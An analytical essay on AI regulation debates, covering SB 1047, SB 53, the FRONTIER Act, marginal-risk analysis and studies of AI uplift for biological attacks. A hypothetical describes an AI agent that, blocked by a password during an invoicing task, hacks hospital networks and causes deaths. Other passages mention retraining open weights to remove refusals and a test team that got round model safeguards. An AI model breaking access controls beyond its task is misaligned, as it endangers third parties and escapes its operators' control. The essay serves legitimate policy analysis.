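Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a very capable model. Somebody downloads it anonymously, retrains it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and uses it to break into a hospital group's computers. The emergency departments close for weeks and sixty patients die.

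| | Punishing harmful uses | Duties on the model's developer |
|---|---|---|
| Duty before the attack | The hospitals must protect their network | The developer must test the model, if the law covers it |
| Liability afterwards | The attacker, if the police find one; perhaps the hospitals | The attacker, and the developer if it broke its duties |
| What the rule can prevent | Attacks by people who fear arrest | Publication of a model that tests show to be dangerous |
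| Where it fails | The attacker is anonymous, abroad or indifferent to prison | The tests miss the ability, or the model is foreign or below the threshold |

Under Perault's approach, the attacker has committed several serious crimes, but the police don't know who the attacker is. The families can sue the hospitals for poor security. They might also sue the developer without any new statute, because the common law already imposes a duty of reasonable care, as Ball and Ramakrishnan note. They would have to show that the developer was careless and that its carelessness caused an attack somebody else chose to commit. Since an extortionist would not file an impact assessment, IBM's proposal to require them would not help in this case.

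Supporters of this approach would put more effort into defence. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* recommends that the government buy advanced defensive AI and that antitrust law let AI companies share information about misuse. It also claims that AI creates no "net-new incremental risk" in cyberattacks, because it strengthens attackers and defenders alike. The same passage warns that AI could let many more people attack critical infrastructure, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. In 2023, Ng expected AI to favour defenders in general, but acknowledged that a hostile state might use it against a regional bank that could not keep up. Hospitals, like regional banks, are less able to keep up than a company such as Google.

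Under model-based rules, the developer would have had to check before publication whether its model could help with such an attack. If it could, the developer might keep the weights private and offer access through its own servers, where it could watch for abuse and cut off users. This is the only step at which a rule could have stopped the attacker without anyone knowing who the attacker was. It still might not have stopped the attack if the attacker could download a comparable foreign model.

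SB 53 counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so an attack that a person directed would probably fall outside it. The federal FRONTIER Act would close part of this gap. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, lists help with a "cyber weapon" among the catastrophic risks, but only if the help is "not otherwise publicly available". The Act may therefore not cover help from a developer's model if anyone can get the same help by downloading a foreign one.

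In a variation on this case, a company that supplies the hospitals asks an AI agent to reconcile some invoices. The agent is blocked by a password, breaks into the hospitals' network to get around it, and disables the same systems. Sixty people die, though nobody intended any harm. Criminal law on hacking generally requires a person who meant to gain access, and here there is none. Perault's rule that the perpetrator is responsible whatever the tool therefore has no one to apply to. IBM's approach does little better, because reconciling invoices would not appear on a list of high-risk uses. The supplier may be liable for negligence, but the developer, not the supplier, had the means to examine how the agent would behave when blocked. SB 53 would cover this attack, although it did not cover the one a human directed.

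If the agent breaks in during the developer's own test, the use-based approach works somewhat better, because the developer is then the user. Lawmakers could count testing as a use, which Ng did not, and add "running an agent that can reach outside networks" to the list of dangerous uses. This rule would be sensible, but it would apply to developers because of what their models can do, so its effect would be very close to that of a model-based rule.

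### Rules for large companies

Ng was right that size is a poor proxy for danger, and some of the best evidence comes from people who want frontier AI regulation. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model that improves its answers by using more computation on each question. Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that o1-mini, a far smaller version, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold in SB 1047. Training computation is also hard to count. Legislators have to decide whether to include the computation a company uses to generate artificial training data, or to restart a run that crashed halfway.

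A law could instead apply to any model with a dangerous ability. That would give developers a reason not to look for one.

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the company that develops the AI. Their sample statute covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the past calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The developer would be accountable for its conduct as a whole, including how it trains and tests models, uses them internally, protects its technical secrets and screens its staff. They think AI systems are more like a bank's products than like drugs, because a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight, while a pill seldom becomes more dangerous because of what its manufacturer does after it leaves the factory. Regular disclosures from the company would also spare regulators from deciding when a modified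 model counts as a new one.

A spending threshold is also a measure of size, but Ng himself had cited the stricter workplace safety rules for large employers as a good way to protect people without crushing small firms.

Ball and Ramakrishnan name two weaknesses in their proposal. A company could split its spending among subsidiaries, although courts and regulators already have ways to treat related firms as one. The more serious weakness is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies well below the threshold. If the model in the hospital attack came from a small laboratory, the rule would not have covered it. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit to having no very good answer for models behind the frontier. They write that strict rules on possessing such models could threaten personal liberty, and they would rather see massive investment in making critical infrastructure harder to attack. On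 that point they agree with Ng and Andreessen Horowitz. The proposal also leaves open what the companies must do, which could be anything from publishing reports to undergoing inspections like those at nuclear power stations.

The FRONTIER Act sets thresholds for both models and companies. According to the summary in PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, a frontier model is one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and the heavier duties depend on the developer's revenue and spending. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over 36 months, about a third of the annual rate in the Carnegie proposal. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) counts spending regardless of how the company accounts for it and includes affiliates in the totals, which would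 block some of the easier ways to evade the thresholds. But the company thresholds apply only to developers that have trained a frontier model, so the bill keeps the computing threshold that Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted to avoid.

Under the bill, licensed private assessors would also judge whether the very large developers' safety plans are adequate. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, objects that a shortage of assessors could have the same effect as a ban.

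### What is left of the argument

The claim that the law should leave developers alone fails, and its leading proponents never held it consistently. Montgomery wanted the law to make developers disclose how they built a model, how it performs and what data they used. Ng wanted the law to require transparency from companies with many users. According to The Daily Upside's *Silicon Valley's Most Prestigious VC Pitches AI Regulatory Ideas to Congress*, Andreessen Horowitz sent its federal roadmap to lawmakers in December 2025, the week after Trump's executive order against state AI laws. By then the firm was suggesting that a federal office test whether models could help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or evade human control. It also accepted a national standard requiring developers to disclose such things as who built a model and what it is for, with an exemption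 for less powerful models.

By arguing about who should regulate the technology, the firm also concedes that somebody may. It wants states to police harmful uses and Congress to take the lead on how companies build models. In a16z's *Who Regulates AI?*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier says that California may set its own speed limits but should not redesign every car's engine, and that the engine is a question for Congress.

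A narrower version of the argument for regulating uses survives the replies. When the harm depends on context, as with hiring, lending, medical devices and most fraud, the law should bind the people who know the context, and existing law often does. A rule on developers needs a separate justification, namely that a model has an ability that is dangerous in almost anyone's hands and that people could not easily get elsewhere. This version also rules out using computation as the sole test of danger, but it does not support the charge that catastrophic harms are speculative.

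People still disagree about what should happen when a test finds dangerous abilities. Andreessen Horowitz's roadmap would have the government measure these abilities so that policy responses are "proportionate", but it doesn't give the office any power to delay a release. Under the roadmap, officials in the hospital case could have known exactly what the model was able to do and still been unable to delay the release of its weights.

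## California, 2024: SB 1047 and the charge of "hypothetical" harm

SB 1047, a California bill that Andreessen Horowitz opposed in 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a large model that carried an unreasonable risk of causing a "critical harm" or of materially helping someone to cause one.

### What the bill required

As sent to the governor, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, along with models made by heavily retraining one of those. Before training began, it required developers to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol that included a way to test for critical harms. It also required them to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General,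 who could sue, and to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026.

SB 1047 defined a critical harm as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The term also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity counted too. The legislature did not say how many deaths make mass casualties, but SB 53 later set a threshold of 50. SB 1047 covered cyberattacks more broadly than SB 53 because it included models that gave a human attacker precise instructions. It could therefore have applied to the directed attack on a hospital network that SB 53 would probably miss.

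The Assembly passed the bill by 41 votes to 16, as KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'* reported, and the Senate approved the amended version on 29 August 2024. Committee hearings had left little time for evidence. In CalMatters' transcript of the 18 June hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), the chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, allows two witnesses on each side two minutes each. The Assembly's Judiciary Committee set similar limits on 2 July. Each hearing therefore had about eight minutes of main testimony, apart from members' questions, so most of the detailed argument is in letters and committee staff analyses.

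### "Speculative fiction" and "entirely theoretical"

As early as 11 March, Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology industry association, told the chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill forced developers to write "speculative fiction" about machines running amok and other nightmares with "no basis in reality". Its better point was that the draft then before the committee asked developers to determine that a model was safe before they trained it, when nobody could yet know what it would be able to do.

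The legislature largely met this objection. The final text requires a protocol and a test plan before training, but developers don't have to judge whether a model poses an unreasonable risk until they want to use or release it. In an August article, the California Chamber of Commerce still told its members that developers would have to make a "positive safety determination" before training, though committee staff had listed no such duty in their June summary of the amended bill.

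In August, the trade association NetChoice (2024) and seven other groups, including Chamber of Progress, asked Governor Newsom to veto the bill. They called the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had misused a foundation model to cause mass casualties. They also argued, quoting an academic study they cited through a press release, that large language models cannot learn independently or acquire new skills and so pose no existential threat.

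Nobody disputed that no such attack had happened, but the study does little to support the eight groups' case. A model trained on a great deal of virology would not need to acquire any new skill to coach someone through growing a pathogen. If the study was right, it ruled out one route to extinction, which isn't part of the bill's definition of critical harm. The eight groups said the bill's fundamental problem was that it regulated the development of models rather than their misuse.

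The best-known academic critics were more careful than the trade groups. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist often called the "godmother of AI", attacked the bill in *Fortune* on 6 August. According to CalChamber, which also opposed the bill, she called it well-meaning but said it failed "to address the very real issues it was authored to solve". She argued, without treating the harms as imaginary, that developers cannot predict every use of a model, that they would respond to penalties by holding back, and that university researchers, who depend on models they can download, would suffer most.

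Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* reports that Andrew Ng repeated his distinction between a technology and its applications, and added that AI, like the electric motor, has vastly more beneficial uses than harmful ones. That is surely true, but the number of harmful uses doesn't measure how severe they are. Most ammonium nitrate is used as fertilizer, and governments still monitor who buys it because it can also be made into explosives. The article also quotes Kenneth Stanley, another AI researcher, who said the bill itself seemed like science fiction and that he wanted a narrower one about near-term harms.

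Researchers and students from seven University of California campuses, the University of Southern California and Stanford applied the word "hypothetical" to the bill's public benefits, which they also called "questionable" and "unscientific". They objected that risk forecasting and tests of a model's abilities were unscientific too. This objection is harder to answer because, even if the danger exists, it may be unclear how anyone would know whether the law had reduced it.

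The bill's supporters on the Assembly's staff came closest to conceding the uncertainty. In *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for the June hearing, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection asked whether GPT-4 could cause a critical harm and answered, "Possible, but unlikely". The bill's threshold was roughly ten times the computation used to train the most advanced models of the day, and the staff acknowledged that models of that size might turn out "completely harmless". They therefore wanted regulators to be able to change the threshold starting in 2027.

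The staff also found a real fault in the draft, which held the original developer responsible for a model until someone else had retrained it with nearly a third of the original computation. OpenAI had said that its models' behaviour begins to change after retraining on roughly 200,000 tokens (word fragments), whereas leaked and possibly unreliable figures put GPT-4's original training at 13 trillion. Someone else could therefore change a model substantially with very little computation while the developer stayed responsible for it. The staff wrote that it was unclear whether developers could guarantee safety under that rule.

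### Lofgren's letter and Wiener's reply

The fullest exchange was between two Democrats who both wanted AI regulation. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Scott Wiener on 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). He answered four days later in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener, 2024).

| Question | Lofgren, 7 August | Wiener, 11 August |
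|---|---|---|
| What harms does the bill address? | "Hypothetical existential risks", with little scientific evidence of mass casualties | New pathogens and attacks on the power grid or the banks, which are catastrophic but "not necessarily existential" |
| What about present harms? | The bill largely ignores misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes, environmental damage and lost jobs | Nine other bills before the legislature address discrimination, deepfakes and misinformation |
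| Can anyone test for the danger? | Not with confidence, because the standards do not exist yet | Draft federal guidance exists, and the companies have already promised to run tests |
| What happens to open models? | Developers will stop releasing them, and "kill switches" will frighten off anyone who builds on them | The shutdown duty ends once a model leaves the developer's possession |
| Will companies leave? | There is a real risk that they will, or that they will withhold models from California | People said the same about the state's privacy law, and were wrong |

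Wiener was right that the text of SB 1047 did not depend on extinction, but Lofgren had a basis for connecting the two, and anyone reading the public file could reasonably have concluded that the bill was about human extinction. The Assembly staff opened their analysis with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies that mentions human extinction, then described the amended bill as a strong framework for oversight in the face of that danger. They also quoted the 2023 pause letter and the one-sentence statement on extinction. One of the bill's sponsors was the political arm of the group that had published that statement.

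Wiener overstated his evidence when he called the risks "well-documented". He cited press reports quoting an expert who had tested one model and said such tools had gone from "absolute crap" to "quite good" in a year, and reporting that the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt expected models to be able to create novel pathogens soon. He also cited acknowledgements of the risks by OpenAI, in its report on GPT-4, and by Anthropic, in Amodei's Senate testimony. These sources show that well-informed people were worried and that the models were improving. Tests were needed to establish whether any model already gave real help with a weapon, and Wiener cited no test result that outsiders could check.

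His list of nine bills was a stronger reply. One would have made large platforms block or label deceptive election content, another would have required impact assessments for software that makes decisions about people, and a third extended the law on child pornography to images generated by AI. He explained that Congress tends to bundle proposals, while Sacramento takes them one at a time. The session had begun with more than 50 AI bills, and about 30 were still alive. He added that some of the companies fighting SB 1047 also opposed some or all of these bills, which weakens the companies' appeals to present harms, though not Lofgren's. His list did not cover two of the five harms she had named, environmental damage and lost jobs.

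Each side could cite a version of the bill on whether the shutdown requirement covered models outside the developer's control. The June summary defined a full shutdown as stopping "a covered model", with no limit on who held it. The final version limits the definition to a covered model "controlled by a developer", which settles the question in Wiener's favour. Lofgren's fear that no entrepreneur would build on a model its maker could switch off also seems exaggerated, since any business that rents access to a model over the internet already runs that risk.

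Lofgren's strongest point was that a company can't know whether it has taken reasonable care against a critical harm if nobody agrees how to test for one. Wiener answered that a legislature that waits for complete clarity will never pass anything, and that the largest developers had already promised the White House and a summit in Seoul to do such testing. If no meaningful test existed, the companies had promised something they could not deliver. But a careful company might reasonably promise to try such testing and still resist a duty that the Attorney General can enforce.

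After the legislature amended the bill again in mid-August, Lofgren wrote once more, with Anna Eshoo, another California Democrat in the House. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) objected that the bill put "speculative misuse" ahead of already demonstrable misuse, such as scams and non-consensual pornography. They no longer spoke of existential risks. They wanted to prevent AI-assisted weapon-making through federal control of the physical tools it requires. They also pointed out that California could not stop a developer in another state from publishing a model that Californians would download.

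Controlling physical tools is a serious alternative, and it makes sense only if the danger is worth guarding against. It would not prevent a cyberattack, which needs only a computer. The point about other states applies to any state law on software. Wiener maintained that the bill applied to every developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. Andreessen Horowitz had read an earlier version as requiring no such link to the state, and the final definitions of "developer" and "person" do not mention one.

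On 15 August, eight House Democrats from California asked Newsom, a fellow Democrat, to veto the bill, and former Speaker Nancy Pelosi called it "ill-informed". KQED also noted that some prominent industry figures who had raised safety concerns were now calling those concerns science fiction.

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) answered that last charge in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, sent on the same day as Lofgren's first letter. (Lawrence Lessig is a law professor at Harvard.) They called the bill "the bare minimum" and said it required neither licences nor official permission to release a model. They conceded that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain but said that, as people who understood the systems, they could confidently call them "probable and significant enough" to justify tests and precautions. They gave no probability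 estimate that others could examine, so the claim rests on their authority.

They also argued that if the risks really were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. This is partly right, since a company certain that its model can't cause a catastrophe has no reason to fear damages for one, but it still has to pay auditors and lawyers.

### Marginal risk

Lofgren supported her remark about scientific evidence with *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a 2024 paper by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 25 researchers in all. The paper is about marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to what people can already do without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a would-be poisoner succeeds once in 1,000 attempts with a search engine, and 1.2 times in 1,000 with both a search engine and a chatbot. The chatbot's marginal risk is the extra 0.2 successes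 per 1,000 attempts. A researcher who shows only that the chatbot answers questions about toxins has measured neither success rate.

Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for estimating the difference. The analyst identifies the threat and who would carry it out, describes how much of that harm already happens, and describes existing defences. The analyst then gives evidence that openly released models make things worse, assesses how easily new defences could cope, and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven published studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six of the studies incomplete.

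They worked through two kinds of misuse. They judged the added risk low for software that finds security flaws, because such tools have existed for years and defenders use them too. For fake sexual images they found it considerable, because anyone can adapt an open model to depict a particular person, the adapted model runs on a phone, and victims had already come forward. On biological weapons, they noted that accurate information about dangerous pathogens is already online, that two recent studies had found no significant gain from using a language model, and that information may not be the main obstacle to making such weapons.

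Lofgren could fairly conclude from this that deepfake pornography was a proven harm and AI-assisted bioweapons were not, but not that the weapons risk was small. Kapoor and colleagues wrote that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed but is insufficient by itself to demonstrate an increased risk, and they expected the risk to change as models improved. They also set aside AI takeover, which they called speculative, and said their method cannot deal with dangers nobody has thought of yet.

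The paper also addresses a narrower question than the bill raised. It mainly compares open models with everything else, including closed models. SB 1047 covered both open and closed models, but only those far larger than the models available when the paper appeared.

The legislature had already written the idea of marginal risk into the bill. The final text, like SB 53 later, excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

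### How much evidence a precaution needs

The NetChoice letter implies that a legislature should wait for a real case of harm before regulating. Nobody applies that standard to nuclear power stations, and it works poorly for rare disasters generally. The usual alternative is to compare a rule's cost with the damage it is expected to prevent.

Suppose a rule costs $5 million a year and cuts the chance of a disaster by a fifth. If the disaster would do $500 million of damage and its yearly chance without the rule is *p*, the rule prevents on average *p* × 1/5 × $500 million of damage a year, or *p* × $100 million. It breaks even when *p* is 5%. If the disaster would do $50 billion of damage, the rule breaks even when *p* is 0.05%, or one disaster in 2,000 years. These numbers are invented, except for the $500 million, which is the damage at which SB 1047 counted an attack on infrastructure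 as a critical harm.

| Invented case | Break-even yearly chance, $500 million of damage | Break-even yearly chance, $50 billion of damage |
|---|---|---|
| Costs $5 million a year, cuts the chance by a fifth | 5% | 0.05% |
| Costs $5 million a year, cuts the chance by a twentieth | 20% | 0.2% |
| Costs $50 million a year, cuts the chance by a fifth | 50% | 0.5% |

The smallest disasters the bill covered would justify it only if a legislator thought them fairly likely, and in 2024 nobody had shown that they were. For a very large disaster, a modest suspicion backed by a credible mechanism would be enough.

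The absence of a disaster before the letter was also weak evidence that the risk was low. If the chance of a disaster had been 5% in each of the two preceding years, there would still have been about a 90% chance of seeing none (0.95 × 0.95). At 0.05% a year, that chance would have been 99.9%. People should therefore have expected "no real-world examples" in August 2024, whether or not the bill was worthwhile.

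The calculation leaves out a good deal, including that nobody knew *p*. Aviation engineers can count crashes, but expert estimates of *p* ranged from negligible to several per cent a year, and the calculation justifies the rule at some of those estimates and not at others. Assuming a larger disaster does not solve this problem unless somebody can explain how it would happen.

Lost benefits count as costs of the rule, but they are hard to estimate in dollars. A company's compliance budget doesn't include the loss when Li's students can't get a good model to study or a medical tool comes out a year late, so the last row of the table may be nearer the truth than the first. The opponents also doubted that the rule would work. If dangerous models came mainly from small laboratories or from abroad, the rule would reduce the risk by almost nothing, and a rule that doesn't reduce the risk can't break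 even, however likely the disaster is.

The calculation omits a point in the bill's favour, which is that mandatory tests produce information about *p*. After three years, a legislature could use that information to repeal the law if the largest models proved harmless, or to tighten it if they proved harmful.

### The opponents' own forecasts

People who asked for demonstrated harm also relied on predictions. Lofgren expected developers to stop releasing open models. She also warned that firms might incorporate elsewhere, which she called "not entirely speculative" because Meta had just withheld some models from Europe. In a letter to Wiener on 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) predicted that the bill would drive developers out of California, perhaps as far as China, and called it a "virtual certainty" that its thresholds would soon catch many start-ups.

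The firm based that last forecast partly on a mistake. It counted three existing models trained with more than 3 × 10^25 operations and expected the number to at least triple within a year. But that threshold was for retraining a model that the bill already covered. The threshold for a model built from scratch was 10^26, and Assembly staff had found no model close to it. The firm had a stronger complaint about retraining, which had no minimum cost in the version of the bill it reviewed. The final text added a $10 million minimum.

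Nobody can check the main predictions directly, because they were about what companies would do under the law, and Newsom vetoed it. The indirect evidence is thin. Andreessen Horowitz listed companies that had moved or expanded outside California, but the moves it named, by Tesla and HP among others, dated from 2020 and 2021, well before any AI bill. Meta and Apple had withheld AI products from the EU, which is decent evidence that companies hold products back from places with strict rules, but neither had moved its headquarters because of them. Wiener countered that California had stayed the centre of the industry after its privacy law, but he gave no figures.

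SB 53, in force since January 2026, is a poor test of the predictions about SB 1047 because it is a milder law. It mostly requires developers to publish plans and report incidents, and it lacks the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models that Lofgren and Li expected to deter open developers. Companies might stay and keep publishing open models under SB 53 even if they would not have done so under SB 1047.

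The harm from a pandemic is harder to reverse than the harm from overregulation, though, because the people it kills can't be brought back. A state that sees companies leaving can amend its law, as California amended SB 1047 several times while it was still a bill, but it may not get every company back.

### The veto

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it could give the public "a false sense of security" by singling out models by cost and computation, when smaller, specialised ones might prove equally dangerous. He also said that it ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted any rule to be based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of how AI systems and their abilities develop.

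Newsom wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that he disagreed with those who said there was no problem to solve. Yet, much as Lofgren had in August, he also praised federal work on "demonstrable" risks and bills about "specific, known risks", more than a dozen of which he had signed in the previous 30 days. Lofgren welcomed the veto the same day and repeated that any framework should rest on empirical data (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024).

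Senator Scott Wiener complained in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that Newsom had found the bill both too weak and too strong. He called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". Both criticisms can be true of a law aimed at the wrong models. But covering the small models Newsom said the bill missed would have required a wider law, and his test of high-risk settings would not catch a chatbot that helps someone in a garage.

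Newsom's demand for a trajectory analysis was more reasonable than it sounded to the bill's supporters, because a threshold fixed in 2024 would have been a guess about models that did not yet exist. The bill addressed this problem by requiring a state agency to revise the threshold every year from 2027, a provision Newsom's message does not mention.

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he announced that he would work on the analysis with Li and other researchers, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The legislature took up SB 53 in January 2025, before anyone could have learned much from that analysis. The new law partly adopted the demand for demonstrated harm. Among other changes, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that the legislature narrowed certain categories of reportable safety incident to those that actually result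 in harm, so developers need not report near misses in those categories to the state.

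## Developers' own test results as evidence before legislatures, 2024 to 2026

In January 2024, OpenAI and RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, published separate experiments on whether chatbots help people prepare a biological attack. Neither found a statistically significant advantage. That August, Zoe Lofgren wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass-casualty harm from advanced models. Over the next two years, developers reported more worrying results, and supporters of regulation began to cite them.

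### Two early studies of planning an attack

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) tested a claim that senators had heard argued for and against. Their examples of the dispute include Amodei's Senate testimony of July 2023 and Ng's statement to Schumer's forum.

Teams of three researchers played attackers, such as a doomsday cult, and wrote plans for a biological attack over seven weeks, with at most 80 hours of work per person. In the main comparison, four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two unnamed language models from the summer of 2023. Experts in biology and security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). No plan was good enough to use, and the average score was 3.52 for teams without a model and 3.30 for teams with one.

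With only twelve teams, the comparison could easily have missed a real effect. The reported figures imply a 95% range from roughly 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better with a model. One of the two models also refused many detailed questions, so the result partly reflects its developer's safeguards, which people can remove from a model they have downloaded.

The people on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a language model. Mouton and colleagues added three teams to one scenario. Two had little experience of biology or language models, and their plans ranked last and third from last among all fifteen, although both teams had a model. The third was skilled at getting round a model's safety rules and had the highest score, 5.24, though fewer judges scored its plan. Its success seems to have come mainly from careful reading of published research, and the model contributed little.

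The exercise covered only planning. Mouton and colleagues thought the laboratory work would probably be harder, and past attacks support that view. In 50 years of records, they found that 36 of 209,706 terrorist attacks used a biological weapon, about one in 5,800, and the median death toll in those 36 was zero.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study in which fifty biologists with doctorates and fifty students answered questions about five stages of making and releasing a biological threat, in sessions of up to five hours. Everyone had the internet, and half of each group also had GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions. On a ten-point scale of accuracy, GPT-4 raised the biologists' average by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25. Researchers call such a gain over existing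 tools "uplift" and usually measure marginal risk this way. OpenAI called this uplift mild at most and too small to be conclusive.

Walsh (2024) disputed that conclusion in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. OpenAI had applied a statistical correction that raised the threshold for significance, a common precaution when a study makes many comparisons. Walsh wrote that the results would have been significant without the correction, and that the same differences in score could have been significant with more participants. He thought both teams had perhaps overstated their reassuring conclusions, since RAND had measured only planning and OpenAI only access to information.

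Opponents of SB 1047 mostly relied on secondhand accounts of these results. The footnotes to Lofgren's letter, published by House Science Committee Democrats, name neither study, though they cite the paper by Kapoor and colleagues that mentioned such results. On open models, she cited the federal National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which had advised the government in July 2024 to monitor them but not restrict them for now. The January studies were too small, and too far removed from laboratory work, to show that the risk was low.

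In 2024, tests of how well AI models help people with laboratory work had barely begun. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) described one that Los Alamos National Laboratory had started that July, in which people asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for help with standard tasks such as keeping cells alive.

### From test results to ratings

After that, most of what legislators heard about came from system cards, usually as a rating rather than a score. To produce a rating, a company decides in advance which abilities would be dangerous and what safeguards each level of ability would require. It then tests the model with sets of questions, with experts who try to extract dangerous help, or with volunteers who attempt a task with and without the model. Its managers judge whether the results reach one of those levels. The company therefore chooses the dangers,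 the tests and the thresholds, and also decides the rating.

In September 2024, while SB 1047 awaited Newsom's decision, OpenAI published the system card for o1. OpenAI rated the model "medium" for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to the card, o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat but did not enable non-experts to make one. Bengio told the *Financial Times* that, if the rating was right, a law like SB 1047 had become more urgent. An opponent could have cited the same card to argue that a model that helps only experts adds few new attackers.

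In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models had needed. The safeguards were meant mainly to keep the model from helping with weapons of mass destruction and to prevent theft of its weights. Anthropic called this a precaution, because it had not established that Opus 4 crossed the capability threshold requiring these safeguards but could no longer rule that out.

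OpenAI took a similar step in July, when it gave a "High" biology rating to ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. This too was a precaution, taken without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice do severe harm. In June, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, had said he expected some successors of its o3 model to reach that level (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI explained in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it did not think it acceptable to "wait and see" whether an attack happened before deciding how strong its safeguards should be.

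Under a precautionary rating, the company treats a model as dangerous until it can show otherwise. This reverses the burden of proof, as Price had recommended for AI that might end the species. A senator who cites "High" as proof that the model can help a novice build a weapon therefore misreads the rating. An opponent who replies that nothing has been proved is correct, but still has to explain why a company would accept the expense, and annoy its customers, to guard against a danger it thought imaginary. One explanation is that a rating also advertises a powerful product. The rating alone does not show whether caution or publicity was the stronger motive.

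### The California expert report

The report Newsom commissioned after his veto came out on 17 June 2025, between Anthropic's decision and OpenAI's. Fei-Fei Li, who had attacked SB 1047 in *Fortune*, led the working group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. They endorsed no bill but recommended a policy of "trust, but verify".

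In September 2025, when SB 53 was on the governor's desk, Senator Scott Wiener's office issued a press release, *What They Are Saying*, that reproduced the passage that mattered most to supporters. In it, the working group wrote that evidence of loss of control, and of models contributing to weapons risks for novices, had grown since its March draft. It added that the companies' "own reporting reveals concerning capability jumps across threat categories".

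The panel's report gave Wiener much better evidence than he had when he answered Lofgren the year before, when he relied mostly on press reports and the companies' general acknowledgements of risk. The governor had convened the panel himself, and one of its leaders had opposed Wiener's earlier bill. The report also relied on statements by companies that would have to comply with his new bill. Newsom had asked for an empirical analysis, and the panel had now told him that the evidence was growing.

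The paragraph that Wiener's office quoted from the experts' report contains no test results. The experts had read a company's account of tests that it had run and judged itself. A legislator who read only the press release could not tell whether "capability jump" meant a higher score on a multiple-choice test or a volunteer who had managed to grow a virus, a large difference when assessing the risk of biological weapons.

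Legislative staff also changed their argument. In 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 1047 as a response to models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". In its July 2025 analysis of SB 53, the committee acknowledged critics' view that the evidence was still too limited to justify regulation. It responded with a dilemma from the *International AI Safety Report*, led by Bengio, that measures based on limited evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared if AI abilities improve suddenly.

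SB 53 responds to this dilemma by making developers publish evidence. The July version would have required large developers releasing a model to publish the results of their risk assessments, explain how far outsiders could reproduce them and, if the release posed a catastrophic risk, say why they went ahead anyway. It also prohibited materially false or misleading statements about such risks, and the committee proposed annual outside audits from 2030. The law that Newsom signed requires summaries of the assessments but not the audits.

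The July version of the bill prescribed no standard for the tests, so two companies could publish honest results that nobody could compare. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs the AI company Elicit, was therefore too optimistic when he said in Wiener's press release that the bill would help provide "all the evidence we need" for informed policy.

### What happened in a laboratory

The most direct test so far of the claim about novices began nine days after the California report appeared. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 volunteers around Boston, most of them undergraduates and none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

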